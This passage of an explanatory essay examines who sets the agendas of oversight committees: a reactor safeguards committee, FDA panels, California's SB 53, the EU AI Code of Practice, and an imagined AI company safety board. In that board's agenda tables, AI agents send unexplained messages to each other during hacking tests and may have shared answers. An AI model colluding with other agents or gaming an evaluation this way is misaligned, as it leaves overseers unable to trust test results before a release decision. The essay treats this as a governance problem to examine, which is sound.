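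In 2021, the reactor safeguards committee's bylaws listed individual members and outside stakeholders among those who could identify potential agenda items. The 2026 bylaws drop that list. Staff now prepare the agenda, and both the chair and a federal officer must approve it. US law already requires a federal officer's approval for most advisory committees' agendas. A presidential order also requires the committee to focus its licensing reviews on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy".

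That focus might reduce crowding out, because the committee would spend less time on familiar designs and have more for new ones. But somebody has to decide what is novel, and a familiar design can have an unfamiliar fault. A majority of members can still call a special meeting on a subject. A single member who thinks the committee has left a safety concern unaddressed can send personal views to the Commission or its staff, but cannot use the committee's resources to prepare the technical content. In 2021, such a member could write an individual report, and colleagues could sign it.

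Members of the FDA's panels have even less say over their agendas. A chair who wants a vote on an additional question should first check with FDA officials that it is appropriate for the meeting. One reason is that a new question might involve a company in which a panel member has a financial interest. But the check also lets the agency influence which advice it gets.

With an unlimited right to add items, one member could fill every agenda with minor matters such as the website. A board might ask for half a page with each request explaining what would change depending on the decision. It might also let the chair move minor requests to the consent package, but never delete them. Nobody appears to have measured how a right to add items affects a committee's decisions. The case for it rests mainly on Romer and Rosenthal's logic and on incidents that boards heard about late.

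### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large developers to have safety frameworks. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must describe how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also describe its internal governance practices for carrying out these processes. Neither requirement calls for a safety board or a particular agenda for one. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

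The law could still make a company's voluntary agenda rule binding. If a developer wrote in its framework that any director may add an item to the safety committee's agenda, it would have to follow that rule. It would also have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change to the framework.

SB 53's whistleblower protections come closest to affecting an agenda directly. Large developers must give employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. This lets a concern reach the directors without a manager having to propose it. However, the law does not require the directors to discuss it, and a quarterly report could arrive too late if the company is about to resume a risky test.

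The European Union's code for general-purpose AI models, the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), gives more detail on who is responsible. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories commit to deciding whether to proceed with a model based on whether its risks are acceptable. They also commit to defining responsibility for those risks at all levels of the organisation and giving the responsible people appropriate resources. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, counts five levels, starting with the company's supervisory body or another independent body such as a council or board. The commitment on resources could help directors who lack staff, but none of the chapter's ten commitments prescribes what a board must discuss, in what order or for how long.

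The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing the code is optional and that companies can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission was due to gain powers to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. The code and the Act therefore leave a company free to put its hardest evaluation question last on the agenda, after a long debate about a minor item such as its website.

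### A two-hour meeting, before and after

An imaginary board has five members, including one evaluation specialist, and 120 minutes to cover six items. Under its old habits, management sets the order of the items, and people discuss each one until they tire of it.

| Old order | Item | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Last meeting's minutes and future dates | 10 |
| 2 | Forty style edits to the safety framework, including a new name for the top risk level | 40 |
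| 3 | The board's page on the company website | 25 |
| 4 | Changing "will" to "may" in a promise of outside testing | 20 |
| 5 | Results of hacking tests on a new model, and whether to release it | 20 |
| 6 | Unexplained messages between AI agents during those tests | 5 |

Before the next meeting of this kind, the board adopts the rules.

| New order | Item | Minutes | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
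| 1 | Messages between agents | 25 | An outside evaluator used the right to add an item. If the agents shared answers, the test results may be unreliable, so the board needs to hear this before it votes on a release. |
| 2 | Hacking tests and release | 60 | The specialist reports for 15 minutes as lead reviewer, members ask questions for 30, and they spend 15 discussing and voting on two written questions. Members can amend the release proposal. |
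| 3 | "Will" to "may" | 20 | The edit changes who must act, so it cannot go in the consent package. It keeps its old time because the discussion was worth having. |
| 4 | Minutes and dates | 1 | Consent package. Members sent corrections by email. |
| 5 | Style edits | 4 | Consent package. One member has read all forty and reports any that change a duty, a threshold or a deadline. |
| 6 | Website page | 0 | Staff decide, and members can comment in writing. |
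| | Reserve | 10 | For an item that overruns or that a member removes from the package. |

The extra 40 minutes on the hacking tests are worthwhile only because the specialist has prepared. In the crowding-out formula, with V at 10 and k at 40, increasing the time from 20 minutes to 60 raises the value of the discussion from 3.9 to 7.8. If nobody could use the time and k were 1,000, the same increase in time would raise the value from 0.2 to 0.6.

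During item 5, the member who read the edits reports that edit 31 replaces "many" with "most" in the definition of the top risk level. The drafter had thought "most" read better. The board removes the edit from the package and uses the ten minutes it had in reserve to ask the specialist what difference the change would make. The specialist answers that the new model can already break into many well-defended systems, but probably not most of them. Ten minutes isn't enough to settle the matter, so the board keeps the old wording in force and puts the edit near the top of the next agenda.
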